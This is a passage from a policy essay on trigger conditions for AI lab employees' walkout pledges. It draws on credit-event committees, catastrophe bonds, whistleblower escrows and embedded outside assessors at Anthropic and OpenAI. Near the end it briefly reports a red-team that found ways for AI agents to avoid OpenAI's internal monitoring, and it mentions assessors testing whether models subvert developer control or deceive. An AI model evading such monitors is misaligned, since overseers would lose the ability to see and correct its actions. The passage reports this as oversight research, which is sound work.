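The public-information rule also causes missed triggers. Banks often negotiate loans privately, and a committee that can't see a loan's terms may be unable to tell whether a default on it counts as a credit event. A lender could know that the borrower has failed to pay but be unable to prove a credit event. The tester who can't show her colleagues the test result is in roughly the same position. The review considered letting a law firm read the documents in confidence and report its conclusion, but everyone would then depend on one firm's judgment without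 seeing its full reasons or being able to challenge it. The review also suggested that loan agreements could require the borrower to certify the relevant facts, so that those facts could be used as evidence. Under a pledge, a lab could similarly certify relevant facts in its regular public statements.

Public information can still leave the main question open. *Windstream Services, LLC* (2019), a submission asking a committee to recognize a default, describes a case involving an American company. In December 2017 the investment firm Aurelius declared that Windstream had broken the terms of its bonds and had to repay them at once. Windstream publicly called this baseless. A market participant asked the committee to rule, and it found that no credit event had yet occurred. In February 2019 a federal court decided that Aurelius had been right and that the whole debt had been due since December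 2017. The dispute had been public throughout, but an official answer took 14 months.

A credit event also counts only if it happened within 60 days before the committee receives the question, and Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Determinations Committee Decision* (2020) shows that the committee dates a question from when it has both the request and the public evidence. The Windstream submission warned that a company could escape the contracts by disputing a default for more than 60 days. It argued that each further day without payment was a new default. A 60-day limit would have excluded the Medicare breach, which took 97 days to become public. The drafters of a pledge should therefore settle in advance how long a crossing counts. They could say that it continues until the lab has corrected it and told its staff.

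The credit market has also had false triggers. Some companies agreed with investors who held swaps on them to miss a payment they could easily afford, so that the investors would collect. Mondaq's *ISDA proposes amendments to the 2014 ISDA Credit Derivatives Definitions* describes an optional clause to prevent this, under which a missed payment doesn't count unless it results from, or leads to, a decline in the company's creditworthiness or finances. The clause screens out staged defaults, but somebody now has to judge why the company didn't pay. Similarly, adding "and the delay was not a mere technicality" to a pledge would screen out some false triggers, but somebody would have to judge whether the delay was a technicality.

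### Hurricanes and pandemics

Catastrophe bonds pay out based on measurements instead of reported defaults. Investors put up money and earn interest, but if a disaster meets preset conditions, they lose some or all of their money to the insured government. Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan (2025) explain in *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* that such contracts can pay within days or weeks because nobody has to assess the damage first. Insurance that requires proof of loss typically takes months or years.

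Jamaica bought $150 million of this cover through a bond in 2024. The bond divided the island and the surrounding sea into boxes, each with a threshold for the air pressure at a storm's center, since lower pressure generally means stronger winds. Hurricane Beryl passed just south of the island that July. The trade publication Artemis reported that the storm crossed two boxes, with thresholds of 950 and 940 millibars, but that its pressure wasn't low enough in either. According to Meenan's *Hurricane Beryl*, the bond would have paid at least $45 million if the storm had passed 15 kilometers farther north or its pressure had been 10 millibars lower.

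Jamaica got nothing from the bond, although the government had declared the whole island a disaster area, according to Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond* (2024). Bretton Woods Project's *Jamaica's World Bank-brokered catastrophe bond fails to pay* (2024) quotes a report by Sara Jane Ahmed and Jwala Rambarran saying that the rigid conditions protect investors but leave Jamaica vulnerable. Hurricanes in 2021 and 2022 had also failed to trigger an earlier bond.

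Meenan denies that this was basis risk. Jamaica had bought the bond for storms so severe that they occur about once in 42 years, whereas Beryl was roughly its fifth most damaging storm in 25 years. Other insurance paid $26.9 million and a credit line offered another $207 million, so the government could cover its costs, which Meenan puts at $85 million to $200 million.

I find no contradiction between the two sides' facts.

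They disagree about what Jamaica should have insured. Signatories could easily disagree in the same way about what their pledge was meant to cover after a near miss, if some signed to stop catastrophes and others to stop anything reckless.

The bond paid its full $150 million the next time, when Hurricane Melissa struck in October 2025. World Bank (2025) announced the payout after an outside firm, AIR Worldwide, had checked the storm's pressure and path. World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) reports that the confirmation came nine days after landfall. Jamaica then bought $200 million of new cover with an estimated 3.86% chance of a payout each year, or about once in 26 years. Jamaica seems to have kept the measured trigger and made it easier to reach, though a different firm modeled the risk, so the two estimates may not be strictly comparable.

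The World Bank's pandemic bonds, issued in 2017 to help the poorest countries, did worse. For a coronavirus, the payout conditions included at least 250 deaths, at least 20 in each of two or more countries, 12 weeks since the start of the outbreak, and exponential growth in cases. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) says that COVID-19 first met the growth condition on March 31, 2020. The calculation needed another week of data, so the report confirming this was dated April 16. The money, $195.84 million for 64 countries, was allocated on April 27.

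Devex's *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back* argues that the virus had already taken hold in most countries by then. The World Bank points out that the poorest countries had only 0.62% of the world's reported cases when the outbreak met the conditions. That figure is a weak defense, though, because poor countries had limited means of counting cases. The World Bank did not renew the bonds.

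An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo had already exposed a different weakness in the bonds. They paid nothing in 2019 because too few people had died in a neighboring country, according to the Center for Global Development, a research institute. A separate cash fund, released at a committee's discretion, provided $50 million for the same outbreak.

The Centre for Disaster Protection's *The future of pandemic financing* attributes much of the slowness and complexity to the growth condition, one of seven conditions. Each extra condition prevents some false triggers but causes more real emergencies to be missed. If a real emergency had an independent 90% chance of meeting each of seven conditions in time, it would have only a 48% chance of meeting them all.

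### Where a pledge differs from insurance

A lab's leaders can read the pledge and keep their conduct just outside its terms. Windstream and the staged defaults are closer comparisons than Hurricane Beryl, because people who stood to gain or lose could influence whether the trigger was met, while no one could influence the hurricane.

Insurance money is also still useful after a disaster. Jamaica could put its payout toward rebuilding even though the confirmation came nine days after Melissa struck, whereas a pledge is supposed to prevent the harm. Insurers can estimate the odds from decades of storm records, but nobody has a comparable record of labs crossing red lines, so drafters can't know whether their trigger is closer to 47% or 82%.

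Catastrophe bonds must also attract investors who would rather not pay. GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet* quotes Olga Jonas of the Harvard Global Health Institute, who wrote that making the pandemic bonds attractive meant making a payout less likely. A pledge similarly needs signatories, who bear the burden when it is triggered. Drafters who want 500 names instead of 50 may be tempted to choose a trigger that will almost never oblige anyone to act.

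Finally, nobody can force signatories to walk out the way a court can force an insurer to pay. Signatories who think the trigger fired by mistake will probably stay. False triggers are therefore less dangerous than you would expect from the arithmetic, but a justified walkout is also less certain.

### A model in use before its safeguards are ready

Suppose a lab starts using a new model for its own research on March 1. It has promised monitoring that would catch the model tampering with code, but the monitoring doesn't work until June 1. The lab releases the model on July 1 with a safety report. The signatories' red line is internal use of a model before its safeguards are ready, so the lab is over that line for three months.

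If the pledge allows only public events, a trigger such as "the lab releases a model without the promised safeguards" never fires, because the monitoring works by July. The drafters could instead base a trigger on the safety report, such as "the report shows that internal use began before the safeguards were ready". This trigger fires on July 1 if the report gives both dates, but the signatories would then walk out a month after the lab had fixed the problem.

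There is still a good case for accepting this loss. A public trigger spares employees from having to leak, reaches all the signatories at once, and is hard to explain away. Madhav and colleagues value triggers partly because triggers protect decisions from the political pressure that builds in a crisis. In March, the lab's leaders would surely say that the monitoring was nearly ready and that a rival was ahead. With a public trigger, signatories would not have to debate those points before acting. And if the trigger misses a crossing, they are arguably no worse off than if they had never signed.

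That last argument is weaker than it looks, because the lab can adapt to the pledge. If leaders know that only public events count, they know they can cross the line internally without triggering the pledge, and they may then cite the lack of a trigger as evidence of good conduct.

Triggers limited to public events can miss private conduct that crosses the red line, which is the main reason to include private facts. A trigger that reads "the lab uses a model internally before its safeguards are ready" matches the red line exactly, and it applies from March 1. Leaders couldn't be sure which employees would find out, and even one engineer who refused to continue might prompt them to finish the monitoring sooner.

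But a trigger whose wording matches the red line may not produce a walkout. Many employees would notice the new model in March, while perhaps only the engineers building its monitoring would know that the monitoring didn't work. If the walkout needed 50 of the 100 signatories and only 30 knew, it would fail unless those 30 told others, and they would have little legal protection for doing so. A trigger that depends on private information therefore needs either a safe way for employees to combine what they know or an outside assessor who can confirm that the trigger has been met.

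Drafters can also look for a public sign that tends to come early. In a 2024 primer on AI companies' safety commitments, the Carnegie Endowment described a similar approach, in which a company leaves a buffer by acting when tests suggest that a dangerous capability is near, before it is clearly present. A pledge could take effect when there are signs that a lab is relying heavily on an unreleased model, without waiting for proof that the safeguards are missing.

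Charnock and colleagues suggest several disclosures that could provide such signs, including how far internal models surpass the public ones, how long they work without human direction, what share of the lab's internal computing they use, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They want labs to report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. Some of this is already public. Anthropic disclosed that it had tested Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours before wide internal deployment, and that staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from it. Publishing more has a drawback, since a rival that sees a lab shift computing power to internal research may speed up its own research.

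Like the broader trigger in the table, an early sign would also be present at many labs that haven't crossed the red line, so it shouldn't set off a walkout by itself. Signatories could respond in stages, much as Jamaica's government pays for ordinary storms with savings and credit and keeps the bond for the worst ones. After an early sign, they could publicly ask the lab whether its safeguards are working, and walk out only if it doesn't confirm within 14 days that they are.

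Using the broader trigger's invented figures, the sign appears at 80 of the 100 labs that have crossed the line and at 180 of the 900 that haven't. Suppose 90% of those 180 labs confirm in time, leaving 18, and a quarter of the 80 avoid a walkout by fixing the problem or lying, leaving 60. Signatories would then walk out at 78 labs and be right at 60 of them, or 77%. Under the original trigger, walkouts were justified at only 40 labs, or 47% of the total.

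In the example, if the lab revealed its use of the model on April 15, the deadline would be April 29, more than a month before the monitoring worked. The lab might well finish the monitoring sooner to avoid the walkout. But the method depends on innocent labs answering. If only half of them did, there would be 90 false walkouts instead of 18, and only 40% of all walkouts would be justified.

Relying on a lab's answers would probably work worst for classified military use, because a lab that hadn't crossed the red line might be legally unable to say so. Signatories who object to such work could make the contract itself their red line. They could then act when the lab announced the deal, without knowing how the customer used the model, but they would also have to oppose some contracts that turn out to be harmless.

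## Combining what separate employees know

A walkout can fail even when the signatories together know enough to justify it. In the biological weapons example, the tester had heard from the engineers that the safeguards were late, so she knew all the relevant facts. More often, perhaps, the testers would know only that the model had failed, the engineers only that the safeguards were late, and the staff who run the computers only that a stronger model was training. Each fact could seem innocent on its own. A failed test matters less if the safeguards are ready, and labs start training runs all the time. Nobody would know that the trigger had been met unless someone combined these facts.

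One team in a lab may therefore know everything while the others know nothing, or several teams may each have information that proves little on its own. Jennifer Gibson, a lawyer who co-founded the whistleblower service Psst, sees the second situation more often. She says in GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers* that people have "fewer and fewer big pieces of the puzzle", and that some who came for help had important information but not enough to risk everything for.

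Sometimes hundreds of people know the same fact and none can mention it. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed OpenAI's old exit agreements, whose existence they had to keep secret. The agreements stayed secret until Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign, said so online in May 2024.

### Three reports from one memo

Employees who pool what they have heard can count the same evidence twice. Suppose a signatory thinks there is a 10% chance that the lab has crossed the line, which is odds of 1 to 9. A colleague then tells her that it has. If such a report is six times as likely when the lab has crossed the line as when it hasn't, she should multiply the odds by six, which gives 6 to 9, or 40%. A second independent report brings the odds to 36 to 9, or 80%, and a third to 216 to 9, or 96%. But if all three colleagues are repeating one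 memo, she has only one piece of evidence and should stay at 40%.

An employee usually won't know whether her colleagues' reports share a source. Suppose each colleague has a 60% chance of reporting a real crossing and a 10% chance of reporting one that didn't happen, and that a memo they all relied on would have the same chances. The table shows what she should believe after three reports.

| Chance that the three reports share a source | Chance that the line has been crossed |
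|---|---|
| 0% | 96% |
| 10% | 72% |
| 50% | 47% |
| 100% | 40% |

Even a small suspicion that colleagues relied on the same source makes their agreement much weaker evidence. Three people who err independently will all be wrong only once in 1,000 times, while a wrong memo makes all three wrong one time in ten. If three colleagues agree and are wrong, a bad memo is therefore a much more likely explanation than three separate mistakes.

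She can protect herself by asking each colleague what he saw himself and what he heard from someone else. This doesn't remove the problem entirely, because eight engineers who watched the same faulty dashboard would all report the same error firsthand.

### How an information escrow works

An information escrow is a service that holds confidential reports and releases them only when a set condition is met. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) designs one mainly for reports of sexual harassment at universities, where a victim may be willing to support a complaint but not to make the first one.

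In their design, a student writes an account of what a professor did and deposits it with an agent independent of the university, who keeps it sealed. If another student deposits an account about the same professor, the agent checks whether the two are similar enough and appear to be written in good faith. If so, the agent sends both to the university's investigators. Neither student knew, when she wrote her account, whether anyone else had written one. Unless the two colluded, the later account can't be a copy of the earlier one, so matching details are strong evidence.

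Ayres and Unkovic considered letting matched students learn each other's names and then decide what to do, but preferred to forward complaints automatically, partly because someone could make a false deposit just to find out who else had complained. A student could turn her deposit into an ordinary complaint at any time, but they leaned toward barring her from withdrawing it for a year or two.

They also simulated the effect of an escrow, using figures they gathered by informally asking professors and students. When 10% of victims were willing to complain alone, the escrow raised a harasser's chance of being investigated from 27.3% to 31.2%. About three-quarters of the complaints deposited were never matched. That share rose to 97.1% when the rule required three complaints instead of two.

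An escrow can also make things worse. When the simulation assumed that 70% of victims would complain alone, investigations fell slightly, from 94.6% to 93.8%, because some people who would have complained openly put their complaint in escrow and waited. A pledge has the same weakness. A tester who would have gone to her manager might instead deposit a report and feel that she had done her part, leaving unfixed a problem that the manager could have dealt with that week.

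### What Callisto has achieved

Callisto, an American nonprofit, runs an escrow for survivors of sexual assault at universities. Data & Society's *Databite No. 56* describes the original version, in which students deposited their contact details and their assailant's name, and the authorities received both if someone else named the same person.

*Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) reports that 13 universities with more than 100,000 students had adopted Callisto. Survivors who visited its website were five times as likely to report an assault as those who didn't, and the average time before a student reported fell from 11 months to 4. But people who seek out a reporting website are probably more willing to report in the first place. The site also explained students' options and let them save a dated record, so Callisto's matching of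 reports may account for only part of any improvement.

Callisto later stopped relying on universities, which had put their reputations ahead of survivors, according to a 2026 article by Arrieta and Crivellini Eger. Since October 2023, anyone with an American university email address has been able to use Callisto directly. A survivor enters an identifier for the assailant, such as a social media handle. When two people enter the same identifier, a legal counselor contacts each separately, and they decide whether to meet, report or do nothing. Callisto moved from the automatic forwarding that Ayres and Unkovic preferred to a system that asks for consent at every stage.

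Matches happen, but rarely. Callisto's *Our Impact* says that survivors in 49 states have opened accounts and that some matches involve three or more people. DLaw Group's *Callisto*, a law firm's web page, puts the rate at about 1 in 40 among survivors who opted into matching. Matches might be more common at a lab, because dozens of employees can witness one event, while a survivor's match depends on another victim of the same person also finding the website.

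Arrieta and Crivellini Eger mention that assailants often enter their own handles, presumably to find out whether anyone has named them. The counselor therefore has to check that each report is genuine before going further. A lab's managers would have the same reason as the assailants to test a pledge's escrow.

### Psst's escrow for tech workers

Psst, founded in September 2024, adapted Callisto's idea to serve employees of tech companies and governments. When Psst opened its online "safe" in January 2025, TIME reported that users can talk to a lawyer immediately or ask the lawyers to do nothing until someone else raises similar concerns.

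According to GIJN, Psst received about 100 requests for help in its first year, and 55 employees submitted something to the safe. Gibson knew of at least one match. Most people so far had wanted to speak to a lawyer right away. So there is evidence that tech workers will use such a service, but very little that matching works for them. *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025) reported that Psst's staff were still doing the matching by hand in August 2025.

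Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab has since built prototypes that would automate the process. Trapp's *Selfhood in the Shadows* explains how a user can prove where she works without giving her name. The software generates a random grocery list, which she emails from her work account to her personal one. She then uploads the email. Its cryptographic signature shows that it came through the company's mail server, and the list shows that she wrote it. This comes close to solving the authentication problem that troubled the LessWrong pledge's author. A small risk remains because a lab that knew of the method could search its mail for odd grocery lists, although the software could use other messages.

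The prototype encrypts each report, splits it into fragments, and stores them on servers run by different organizations. Nobody can read a report until enough reports name the same company and issue, at which point the servers send their fragments to the recipient, who can then read the reports. Applied Social Media Lab's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* gives "AI safety" as an example of an issue. That would be far too broad for a pledge, because it could match a report about a failed weapons test with one about an unanswered email.

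### A yes-or-no escrow for a pledge

A pledge can use a simpler escrow because the signatories have already agreed on what counts as crossing the red line. They only have to answer a yes-or-no question written into the pledge, and don't need to deposit documents or describe what happened.

The biological weapons pledge would have three questions, about the failed test, the late safeguards and the new training run. Every signatory would answer all three on the first of each month. "Yes" would mean "I know this first-hand", and "no" would cover everything else, including "I have no idea". If each question got at least two yeses, the service would send all 100 signatories the same message saying that the trigger had been met, without names or numbers. A tester could answer yes to one question and no to the others, and the service would combine those answers with everyone else's.

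Because everyone answers every month, the lab learns nothing from seeing that an employee has used the service. Arun and colleagues take similar precautions in their escrow design. They want people to register before they have anything to report, for instance when they join a company, and they have the servers file dummy reports at random times.

The message would work much like a public event, since every signatory would receive it and know that the others had too. A walkout of 50 would no longer require 50 people to find out separately, which the earlier calculation gave a 1 in 45,000 chance. A handful of witnesses would be enough if the other signatories trusted the service.

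Arun and colleagues suggest that someone accusing an employer might want 50 or even 5,000 others to join her before her name is revealed. A pledge can set the number of witnesses separately from the number of people who walk out. In *SeCritMass*, Breuer (2024) describes a petition whose signatures stay encrypted until a chosen number of people have signed. After the escrow's message, the pledge's signatories could use such a petition to commit to the walkout, and their names would stay hidden until 50 had signed.

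Answering would still be legally risky, because even a bare "yes" reveals a confidential fact, and California's SB 53 does not protect disclosures to an escrow service. A lab could argue that an employee broke her agreement by answering, even if no match followed. Having a lawyer run the service might help when the fact suggests that the lab has broken the law. A court could also order the operator to hand over its records. In the design by Arun and colleagues, reading an unmatched report requires a majority of the operators, who could be in different countries.

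### How many yeses to require

Requiring several signatories to answer yes guards against a mistaken or malicious report, but the requirement may never be met if few people know of a crossing. The table simplifies the pledge to a single yes-or-no question. It assumes that each person who knows of a crossing has a 50% chance of answering yes, and that at a lab that hasn't crossed the line, each of the 100 signatories has a 1% chance of wrongly answering yes. The last column also assumes that, before anyone answers, there is a 10% chance that the lab has crossed the line, and that eight people would know if it had.

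| Yeses required | Match if two people know | Match if eight people know | False match at an innocent lab | Chance that a match is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 99.6% | 63% | 15% |
| 2 | 25% | 96% | 26% | 29% |
| 3 | 0% | 86% | 8% | 54% |

A rule of three can't work when only two people know, and a lab that had read the pledge could try to make sure that only two did. Even with a rule of three, a match would be right only slightly more than half the time, because the 92 signatories who can't know the answer can still get it wrong.

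The service could accept a yes only from people whose jobs would let them see the fact. If there were 20 of them, including the eight, a match under the rule of two would be right 86% of the time instead of 29%. But this would also narrow the lab's suspects from 100 people to 20.

These figures also assume that employees' mistakes are independent. One wrong memo could lead three people to answer "yes", so "yes" has to mean first-hand knowledge. Someone who checked the reports before any message went out, as Callisto's counselors do, would catch some of these errors. Drafters could even let a single yes start a confidential check, with a walkout only if the check confirms that the line was crossed.

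### Whom the lab would suspect

Fewer employees can answer a more precise question, so those who answer yes are easier to identify. Suppose that only an eight-person team could know that the safeguards were late. Once the message went out under a rule of two, the lab would know that at least two of the eight had answered yes. That would put the chance that any given member was one of them at 25% or more on average, even before the lab considered who had complained in meetings or signed an open letter.

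Ayres and Unkovic make a similar point about publishing running totals. A professor who has just harassed someone can guess who complained if the number of complaints at Yale Law School then rises by one, but he would learn very little from the same rise in the number for all of Yale University. A pledge's escrow should therefore publish no totals.

A manager who had signed the pledge could also falsely answer yes. Under a rule of two, if the message then went out, she would know that somebody else had said yes. Arun and colleagues think every escrow is open to this kind of probing. Their remedy ties each report to a real identity, which a designated authority learns after a match, so that a false reporter risks exposure. For a pledge, that authority could be a lawyer who kept the names confidential, but honest signatories would have to trust the lawyer with their careers. The remedy also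 would not stop a lab from telling one team a false story about late safeguards and waiting to see whether the message goes out.

### Asking an expert without revealing a secret

Employees may know all the facts and still be unsure whether those facts are serious. If a lab pledges "adequate safeguards," an engineer has to decide whether a filter that misses one dangerous request in 50 is adequate, and she may not be able to show the details to anyone qualified to judge.

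Third Opinion lets her ask in general terms. OAISIS (2024), the nonprofit now called AIWI, launched the free service that December. *Launching Third Opinion*, the announcement on LessWrong, says the group had spoken to more than 50 people in the field over about a year. It lists several reasons insiders struggle to judge a concern alone: there is little precedent, few people understand the work, and confidentiality agreements keep insiders from discussing specifics.

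AIWI's *Third Opinion* describes how an employee can put a question to independent experts. She submits it through Tor, software that hides where a message comes from, and leaves out anything confidential or anything that would identify her or her company. Staff help her refine the question and find experts, and they pass answers and follow-up questions back and forth. They delete the conversation after 21 days without activity.

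AIWI gives the example of Tom, who works at a fictional lab that doesn't publish its test results. He first asks, "Should my lab publish their model evals?" With help, he instead asks what should determine whether a lab publishes such results and what leading labs have done. The experts answer after about three weeks, and Tom uses their answers to argue for a policy change at his company.

AIWI still offers the service, but its description does not include how many people have used it or what they did with the answers. AIWI does not guarantee that it will find an expert or that the expert will be right. In its launch announcement, it also acknowledged that a court could force it to share conversations it had not yet deleted.

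Third Opinion could help signatories interpret a pledge's trigger, but it can't tell them whether the trigger has been met, because the expert answers a hypothetical question and never sees the lab's evidence. If the engineer adds enough detail to get a useful answer, a knowledgeable colleague might recognize the lab. Two signatories who separately asked about the same filter wouldn't learn of each other, and if they consulted the same expert, their agreement would be worth little more than one opinion.

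Three weeks is also a long time to wait if training has already begun. Drafters could ask the experts about borderline cases before anyone signs, and include the answers in the pledge. The engineer could then look up whether one miss in 50 is too many, and answer yes or no that day.

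## Confirmation by assessors and review bodies with inside access

Employees who use an information escrow still have to reveal something confidential. An outside assessor can avoid that problem, because the lab has invited it in and agreed beforehand that it may publish. If the assessor then states on its own website that the lab has crossed a line, all the signatories can read the same statement without any of them having leaked anything.

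Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates AI research depends partly on whether the pace of progress has doubled. In its public Risk Report of August 2026, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less definite in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

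METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to audit the Hugging Face break-in, read the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report. It calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July 15 models were low, but thought those models could plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. Readers of the public report in August could not have known how close the models were to that threshold.

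### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had "employee-like access". *Anthropic lets independent researchers look "under the hood"* (Syzov, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. It encourages its employees to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

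That encouragement could help a pledge a great deal. If the testers, engineers and computer staff in the biological weapons example worked at Anthropic, each could presumably tell METR the one fact they knew without breaching confidentiality, since the company has invited them to. METR could put the facts together, look at the test result, and publish a conclusion, whereas an escrow can only count how many people answered yes.

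The tester might still find that METR was working on something else. Its November assessment covered how much AI speeds up research, which has little to do with biological weapons. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture, but it gives its other evaluators less access and narrower publication rights than it gives METR.

METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them. Under the October terms, Anthropic can require METR to remove only information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, confidential legal advice and the design of Anthropic's models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

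For its November assessment, however, METR reports that Anthropic had a much broader right to redact any non-public information. The work had begun in August, before Anthropic announced the new terms, which may explain the difference. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated purpose was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

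Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speedup. METR based these estimates on about fifteen interviews and on internal data about benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

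Signatories who read the redacted report have to take much of it on trust. Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on November 27. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for the company on December 4 that it could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepts that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. An ordinary employee of another lab is unlikely to get more access than a parliamentary committee.

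But the same letter broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. This agreement is useful to a pledge signatory who can't examine the evidence, because an independent assessor and the company both accept the finding, and the company had little reason to concede it if it were false.

METR's staff were at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and published a week later, 85 days after they started. The public waited 113 days to learn that METR thought the July 15 models might have crossed the threshold.

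### Which employees can check the assessor's work

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments before it had employee-like access. In March 2026 it reviewed the company's report on the risk that its Opus 4.6 model would sabotage people's work. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, and METR (2026) judged the redactions on four criteria, including their scope. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR saw five passages omitted from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

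Outsiders can learn from such a review whether a redaction hides something important, which they could not work out from the redacted text alone. Someone other than the chief executive may also request the review, because Anthropic's oversight trust gained new powers in 2026 to ask for outside reviews.

Anthropic's employees are in a better position than outsiders. Under version 3.4 of its safety framework, at least 200 of them receive the unredacted Risk Report. They should therefore have been able to read in August, more than two months before METR published its view, that the company might have exceeded a factor of two. If some of them had signed a pledge, they could have checked METR's reasoning against the unredacted report in November. The other signatories would know that these colleagues existed and could ask them a simple question, such as whether METR had described the report fairly.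 Answering yes would reveal much less than describing the report.

The promise covers Anthropic's own Risk Reports, so signatories may not get to see METR's unredacted assessment. Employees at other labs would have to rely on METR alone unless their company made a similar promise.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to give outside researchers "employee level" access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman promised, and Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

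*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication, but the other limits differ.

| Assessor | What it examines | What might keep a finding from signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
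| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | It covers only that run in the first phase |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behavior | It can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

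The restriction on what Transluce can tell the public would most weaken a pledge about internal deployment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI has not released. Transluce may read that model's raw chain of thought. If it finds something alarming there, it can tell a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete, unredacted findings. It can't tell the public, so signatories wouldn't find out unless the committee or OpenAI chose to act openly.

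Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions. The public could therefore learn of a refusal even when the underlying finding can't be made public. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves the individual staff members who take part.

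Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine training, testing and internal deployment, and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable.

The rule about employees matters most if the assessor is supposed to confirm what signatories already suspect. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a safeguard was switched off for a month. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof, perhaps in the monitoring records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. This would be stronger evidence than an ordinary refusal to comment, because OpenAI would have been asked about an insider's specific claim. It would be more useful the more precisely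 Apollo could describe that claim. Signatories who read only that "OpenAI declined to confirm a statement about its safeguards" would not know what the engineer had alleged.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's seven principles for outside assessors also include time to fix findings before publication. This is sensible when the finding is a security hole, since publishing it early could help an attacker. But it means that a pledge's signatories may learn about a missing safeguard only after the lab has installed it.

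An earlier METR project shows that such work is valuable but can be published late. A researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published on October 22, describes the system as it stood on July 21. The two researchers had found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and when they started, OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all. The report made public, without a leak, the state of a safeguard that is hard for most employees to see. But it came out 93 days after the date it describes, and OpenAI announced that same month that it now monitored every reinforcement learning run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. If signatories had stopped work over the report, they might have been protesting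 against a gap that no longer existed.

### The White House accord's auditors

Outside review may soon spread to more companies. Anthropic and other companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so some auditors may start before they know what to measure the companies against.

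These auditors may turn out to be organizations that already have access. OpenAI presents its four pilots as meeting its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible, although the pilots fall short of Altman's earlier promise. Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

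A pledge drafted in December 2026 can't assume the new auditors will publish anything. Financial auditors of public companies sign a short public opinion and keep their working papers private. A similar opinion on safety controls would work well for a pledge because anyone could check whether the auditor had approved the controls. But companies also hire auditors who report only to the board, and signatories would learn almost nothing from those audits. Drafters at the six companies should read the auditor's terms before naming the auditor in a trigger.

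### Alex Turner's proposal for Google

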